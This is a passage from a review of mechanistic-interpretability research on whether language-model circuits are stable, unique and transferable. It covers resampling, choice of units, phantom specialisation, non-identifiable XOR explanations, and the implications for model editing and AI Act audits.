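In the mixed circuit, 15 per cent of the edges came only from the addition circuit, 55 per cent only from the entity-binding circuit, and 28 per cent from both. The mixed circuit still looks like an excellent explanation of both tasks, so high faithfulness is no evidence that a dataset involves only one mechanism.

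Rai and colleagues next looked for the same problem within single tasks. They made variants of four tasks, for example by adding a third person to IOI, and tested whether the circuit for one variant worked on another. Across three models, they tested 136 pairs of variants. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 pairs, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. Those 7 pairs give the strongest evidence of separate mechanisms, since success in one direction could also mean that one mechanism includes the other. The totals mostly describe entity binding, because 101 of the 136 pairs came from that task.

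Edge overlap was a poor guide to transfer. Median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, and 0.45 for pairs that didn't transfer at all.

Their remedy is to record which edges matter for each prompt, cluster prompts with similar edges and find a circuit for each cluster. When they mixed different tasks, every cluster contained prompts from only one task. The method also largely separated the variants in the seven pairs that hadn't transferred. In four of those pairs, the resulting circuits clearly worked on different variants, compared with two when prompts were grouped at random. For the other 129 pairs, clustering wasn't consistently better than random grouping.

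The clusters are best treated as hypotheses because they depend on the same approximate scores as the circuits, and errors in those scores could create false groups. Rai and colleagues also gave the algorithm the correct number of variants within each task, which an analyst studying a new task wouldn't know.

### Do the units matter more than the data?

Two studies rank some of these choices, because each varied several of them while keeping the model and tasks fixed.

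Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied seven choices in every combination for IOI in GPT-2 small. Fixed rules turned each circuit into a short statement about whether it lay mostly in early, middle or late layers and how large it was. Two randomly chosen analyses gave different statements 73.2 per cent of the time. Mahale then calculated how far this rate would fall if all analysts agreed on one choice:

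| Choice that analysts agree on | Fall in disagreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Measure of the circuit's performance | 13.8 |
| Ablation method | 3.0 |
| Scoring method | 3.0 |
| Size threshold | 2.5 |
| Type of corrupted prompt | 2.2 |
| Prompt wording | 0.8 |
| Sample of prompts | 0.1 |

The method mattered more than the data here, but the comparison isn't quite even because there were seven ablation methods and only two versions of the prompt wording, so disagreement was less likely to come from the data. The ranking also depends on which outcome is measured. The performance measure had the largest effect on the statements but explained only 0.7 per cent of the variation in circuit size, while the combination of ablation method and corrupted prompt explained 78.8 per cent. Much of the disagreement concerned size. Among circuits of equal size, statements about layers alone differed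 27 per cent of the time. Mahale didn't vary the units.

Li and Subramani varied both the units and the scoring method. Switching between the scoring methods EAP-IG and RelP changed the specificity gap by at most 12.7 points, while switching from components to neurons raised it by at least 17 points in nine of ten comparisons. The choice of units therefore affected how task-specific the circuits appeared more than the choice between these two scoring methods did.

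The two studies used different models, tasks and outcomes, so their results can't be combined to rank units first, scoring second and data last. The overlaps that Méloux and colleagues measured can't support that ranking either, because a circuit of heads and a circuit of neurons have no edges in common.

A direct comparison would require drawing many samples of prompts, building component and neuron circuits from each, and calculating the specificity gap for each sample. The difference between units appeared in all five models Li and Subramani tested, so a new sample of similar prompts probably wouldn't remove it. New templates would be a harder test, because Wu and colleagues found that some templates for the same task had almost separate circuits.

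## When different circuits describe the same mechanism

Many of the comparisons so far measured how much a choice matters by how much the resulting circuits overlap. But two circuits with few edges in common can still give compatible accounts of how the model works. The model may have several routes to the same answer, or the search may have picked one of several edges that would have done equally well. Researchers have studied this by listing every valid explanation of a tiny network, and by testing whether circuits that look different in a larger model also behave differently.

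### Every explanation of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to compute Boolean functions. Their main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each, few enough for them to test every possible circuit.

They searched in two directions. Starting from circuits, they ran every subgraph by itself, kept those that got every answer right, and listed every way to read their neurons as logic gates such as AND or OR. Starting from algorithms, they took a formula for XOR and looked for neurons that could represent its intermediate steps. They counted a match as perfect if copying those neurons' values from a run on one input into a run on another always produced the output the formula predicts.

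A search starting from circuits found 85 perfect ones, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each. A search starting from algorithms tested only two formulas and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each formula.

An invented network with four hidden neurons shows how this can happen:

$$h_1 = \max(0, A - B), \quad h_2 = \max(0, B - A), \quad h_3 = \max(0, A + B), \quad h_4 = \max(0, A + B - 1)$$

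The network computes $h_1 + h_2 + h_3 - 2h_4$ and answers 1 if the total is above 0.5.

| A, B | Difference circuit: $h_1 + h_2$ | Counting circuit: $h_3 - 2h_4$ | Full network | Answer of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 | 0 |

The difference circuit checks whether the inputs differ. The counting circuit counts the inputs that are on and cancels the count if both are on. The two circuits share no edges, so their Jaccard index is 0, but both always produce the same output as the network.

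The figure of 535.8 readings overstates how many different explanations there are. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit in another XOR network. Each reading sets a cutoff for every neuron, above which the neuron counts as 1, but the 24 readings use only six sets of cutoffs. Readings with the same cutoffs give every neuron the same 0s and 1s on every input, and differ only in what a gate would do with combinations that never occur. The count of circuits is also too high, because a valid circuit and a larger one that contains it can both count.

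Even so, single explanations were very rare. When Méloux and colleagues retrained the networks many times, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five, and no network had exactly one. Choosing the sparsest circuit didn't reliably leave a single explanation. Networks that had to learn several functions at once had fewer explanations, though the decline stopped at about four functions. A language model learns far more than four tasks, but it also has far more spare components, so we can't extrapolate from these counts to its circuits.

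### Why more data may not help

Circuits found from resampled prompts differ partly because of noise, which more prompts would reduce. In the invented XOR network, both circuits pass even though the table covers every possible input. This is non-identifiability, which means the test can't distinguish the explanations however much data the analyst collects. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists it separately from estimation error for this reason.

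A different test can sometimes help. If either of two parallel routes is enough, a circuit with only one of them will reproduce the model's behaviour, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows that interventions on single components can then restore a unique answer. Here is the XOR network with A = 1 and B = 0:

| Neuron switched off | Full network's answer | Difference circuit predicts | Counting circuit predicts |
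|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $h_3$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each circuit leads to one wrong prediction. Only a description that includes both routes leads to two correct predictions, so the better conclusion is that the network computes XOR twice. Real models can have similar redundancy, such as the backup heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small.

### Seventy-five circuits for one task

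Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for the same problem in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy a word from earlier in a sequence. Each prompt had five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again. The correct next word was the target.

The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a control condition that mixed all four bands in proportion to how often the words occur. They used only lowercase words and matched their lengths across bands. They ran ACDC on three independent draws of words for each of the five conditions in each of five models, which produced 75 circuits.

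In the largest model, circuits from different conditions had an average Jaccard index of 0.37, and circuits for the rarest band of words kept 3.2 per cent of the model's edges, compared with 2.5 per cent for the most common. These differences do not by themselves show that rare words have their own circuitry, because new draws from the same band also gave quite different circuits, as in the resampling studies.

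To find out whether the differences mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues ran each circuit on the words of every other condition, a test called cross-condition transfer. They started with the strict core, the edges found in all five conditions. Then they added a circuit's other edges and measured the gain in accuracy on its own words and on everyone else's:

$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{average gain on the other conditions}}{\text{gain on its own condition}}$$

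| Parameters | Overlap between conditions | Gain on own words | Gain on other words | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.76 | 0.122 | 0.099 | 81% |
| 160 million | 0.56 | 0.304 | 0.282 | 93% |
| 410 million | 0.43 | 0.450 | 0.434 | 96% |
| 1 billion | 0.47 | 0.513 | 0.485 | 94% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.37 | 0.756 | 0.733 | 97% |

The largest model had the least overlap and the best transfer. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this mismatch phantom specialisation, because the circuits look specialised but functional tests give no reliable evidence that they are.

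They describe the added edges as unique to one condition, but the additions seem to have included all of a circuit's edges outside the core, because the gains equal the gap between the strict core and the full circuit in every model. The test is good evidence that whole circuits transfer, but weaker evidence about the edges selected in only one condition.

Other results suggest that those edges matter little. Between 87 and 93 per cent of them appeared in only one of the three draws, and by themselves they recovered none of the circuits' performance. The edges shared by at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of that performance in all but the smallest model. The strict core recovered only 14 per cent in the largest model, probably because different searches kept different versions of the same necessary connection.

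In the largest model, transfer worked better in one direction than the other, which the averages don't show. Circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1 per cent on the two more common ones, but circuits from the common bands scored only 71.7 per cent on the rare ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the rare-word circuits are larger and contain most of the edges in the common-word ones. That is plausible, because a smaller circuit could describe the same mechanism and leave out connections that only harder inputs need. On a second task, subject-verb agreement, transfer efficiency was 94 to 99 per cent. The rare-word circuits weren't consistently larger on that task, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

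The researchers also copied the model's internal state at the last token from one prompt into another. In models with at least 160 million parameters, the output followed the copied state at least 94 per cent of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same band. But this worked best in late layers, such as layer 23 of 24, when the model has already mostly computed the answer. The result therefore shows that the answer has the same format for rare and common words, but not that the model computes it in the same way.

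### Could the test have found two mechanisms?

A method that always finds one mechanism would be useless, so Bayat Makou and colleagues built a task that has two. The first token of each prompt is a cue that determines whether the model has to copy the answer from earlier in the prompt or look it up in a table it memorised during training.

They trained ten small four-layer transformers, and seven learned both rules. In six of those seven, removing the attention heads from the last three layers damaged copying but not memory, and removing the MLP blocks damaged memory but not copying. The circuit analysis covered only these six.

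| | Same rule, different draws | Different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of edges | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Accuracy after transfer | about 100% | 58% |

Each question compared the right answer with the other rule's answer, so 58 per cent is close to guessing. Transfer efficiency between the rules was about zero (−0.06). This makes the word-frequency result much more convincing. But the test was easy, because one rule relied on attention heads and the other on MLP blocks. Mechanisms that share most of their components would be harder to separate.

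The copying study could also have missed small effects. An advantage on a circuit's own words had to be at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, for the study to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Even this estimate treats comparisons that share circuits as independent. The study found an advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points in every model. The advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced activations with zeros, but doing so also reduced the three largest models to almost no accuracy, which left little to measure.

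More importantly for the choice of units, the study compared only edges between whole heads and MLP blocks, so "one mechanism" here means one mechanism at the level of components. It didn't test whether rare and common words use different neurons or learned features inside the same block, where Li and Subramani found most of the differences between tasks. ACDC also keeps or deletes an edge at all token positions together, so two conditions that used an edge at different positions would look the same.

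### Testing edges or testing their sources

Phantom specialisation is easy to miss because of how researchers usually test a circuit in isolation. In an edge-level test, only the circuit's edges carry values from the clean prompt, and all others carry values from the corrupted one. In a source-level test, every component with at least one outgoing edge in the circuit keeps all its outgoing edges clean, including those the search deleted.

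Suppose head P sends information to heads Q and R, and the model answers correctly only if both pass it on. Suppose also that the search has wrongly deleted the edge from P to R.

| Edge | In the circuit? | Edge-level test | Source-level test |
|---|---|---|---|
| P → Q | yes | clean | clean |
| P → R | no | corrupted | clean |
| Q → output | yes | clean | clean |
| R → output | yes | clean | clean |
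| Model's answer | | wrong | right |

P, Q and R each have at least one outgoing edge in the circuit, so the source-level test restores everything and the incomplete circuit passes. The test would give the same result for any other circuit with these three sources.

Bayat Makou and colleagues ran both tests on the strict core, which is deliberately incomplete. Source-level accuracy exceeded edge-level accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 in the largest, where the core recovered little of the task at edge level. A complete circuit that already scores 88 per cent at edge level can gain at most 12 points at source level. But an analyst who used only the source-level test would have thought the strict core nearly sufficient.

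The source-level test in effect treats everything a component sends as one unit. This is reasonable for claims about which components matter, but the test can't support claims about which connections matter.

### Do coarser summaries agree?

If exact edges are unstable, a coarser description might hold up better. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, tested this with transformers trained to predict the next step of short logical proofs in the language Lean. Some proofs need one rule, such as showing "p and q" from p and q. Others combine rules, such as showing "(p and q) or r". They extracted three kinds of circuit:

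- a compact one that preserves the prediction;
- a wider graph that adds the surrounding parts that read, write and route information;
- the smallest graph they found that keeps the loss below a limit.

*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* compared an ordinary model with one in which 75 per cent of the weights were zero. The models' ten highest-scoring groups of connections had an average Jaccard index of 0.163 on proofs that both models solved, about the same as a random baseline of 0.155. The average was 0.666 for the ten attention heads with the most connections, so the paper's July abstract called the set of heads stable.

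Sheng and Fu withdrew that conclusion in the revised version. Many heads had equal scores, and the software broke ties by their order in the list. If 100 heads tie in both models, this rule picks the same first ten for both, even if the models have nothing in common. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028. A separate scoring method that produced no ties at the cutoff gave 0.006, close to the 0.005 expected by chance.

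The low figures don't prove that the models work differently either. We have no reason to expect head 7 in one trained network to do the same job as head 7 in another, so two networks could use the same algorithm and still overlap only by chance. Comparing them properly would require matching heads by what they do.

The ranking of circuits by size was more stable. Sheng and Fu used reinforcement learning to further train models from three different earlier versions, then ranked the resulting models by the share of nodes in their circuits. The ranking stayed the same when they repeated the search for the compact circuit. For the other two graphs, it stayed the same whether they treated each head's query and key inputs as one node or two. It changed when they made the loss limit much stricter. A stable ranking also doesn't mean that the searches found the same parts, since two circuits can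 each contain 5 per cent of the nodes and share none.

They removed from the sparse model the components that appear in the circuit for a combined proof but in none of the circuits for its separate rules. Accuracy on combined proofs fell from at least 97.5 per cent to between 29.5 and 94 per cent, depending on the task, while accuracy on the single-rule proofs stayed at 99.5 per cent or higher. This suggests that combined proofs depend on components that single-rule proofs don't need. However, smaller matched comparisons gave results that varied by task, so it isn't clear that every one of these components is specific to combining rules.

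### Is one explanation enough, or must it be the only one?

One view is that several explanations are acceptable if they predict the same things. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that several circuits for the same language model task are faithful, sparse and complete but barely overlap. It still calls them causally relevant, and proposes that researchers describe a space of equivalent mechanisms instead of looking for a single correct one. Méloux and colleagues point out a similar case in physics, where Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics describe a system differently but predict the same experimental results.

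The opposing view is that a mechanistic explanation should describe how a particular network works, so two incompatible explanations can't both be right. Another paper titled *Position*, from 2026, objects that researchers offer such explanations without stating their assumptions. For example, activation patching supports a causal explanation only if the chosen components cover all the causal pathways and patching doesn't activate a dormant pathway.

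The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because requiring two circuits to predict the same intervention results is a demanding standard. The two XOR circuits reproduce every output but don't meet this standard. When two circuits predict different results for an intervention, the analyst can run it and reject at least one of them. If no intervention distinguishes them, the choice between them has little practical importance. The more serious problem is that researchers often stop after showing that a circuit can reproduce the model's outputs.

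### Locating, editing and auditing

An analyst needs the most uniqueness when claiming to have located a behaviour in particular units, because that claim implies that other units don't do the same job. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested this with two-step questions, such as one that leads from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 MLP neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone. In 28 of 32 cases across three small models, the model then ranked the intermediate answer (such as "France") above the final one (such as "Paris"). Replacing the activations of random neurons never had this effect.

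Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. Often a few neurons were enough to change the answer, and in 17 of the 28 cases two subsets with no neurons in common each changed it. Such pairs existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's lead for the right answer was small, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was large.

These separate subsets need not be separate mechanisms. The neurons' effects roughly added up, so if a group has a total effect of 6, two halves with an effect of 3 each can each overturn a lead of 2 but not a lead of 5. The result does show that changing an answer by intervening on some neurons isn't enough to locate the behaviour in those neurons.

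In a further experiment on a smaller model, setting 12 neurons to zero cut its lead on questions about capitals by 27 per cent. Replacing their activations with values from other capital questions had almost no effect. The model depended on the neurons, but there was no sign that they held information about any particular capital.

Editing can require less, because an analyst who wants to change one answer needs only one intervention that works and has acceptable side effects, even if others would work too. Removing an ability is harder. If the analyst deletes the difference circuit from the XOR network, the counting circuit still produces correct answers. To remove a dangerous ability, the analyst therefore has to look for every way the model can perform it, then test whether the model can still do the task.

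Auditing requires two competent analysts to reach compatible conclusions. Mahale connects this to the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document those systems' general logic. Under the most lenient version of Mahale's proposed rule, a circuit-based statement is fit to file only if at least 80 per cent of reasonable analyses produce it. In the study of GPT-2 small, the most common statement came from only 41 per cent of analyses and attributed the behaviour to many components, mostly in early layers. The next most common came from 28 per cent and attributed it to a few components, mostly in late layers.

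Mahale argues that these circuits behave differently, and so are not another case of phantom specialisation, in which many circuits look different but do the same thing. The median pair of circuits shared 4 per cent of its edges, and their behaviour agreed only about 60 per cent of the time, hardly more than chance would produce (a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 0 means chance). But kappa was also near zero for Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits from the same frequency band, which agreed on 78 to 93 per cent of examples in all but the smallest model. The lower raw agreement between Mahale's circuits is therefore better evidence than kappa that they behave differently. A third of Mahale's circuits had only ten edges, though, so some of the disagreement may come from circuits too small to do the task.

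An audit doesn't necessarily need a unique circuit. An auditor could report the results of specified interventions, such as how accuracy on a fixed set of prompts changes when someone removes a named set of components. A second auditor could repeat that test without finding the same circuit.
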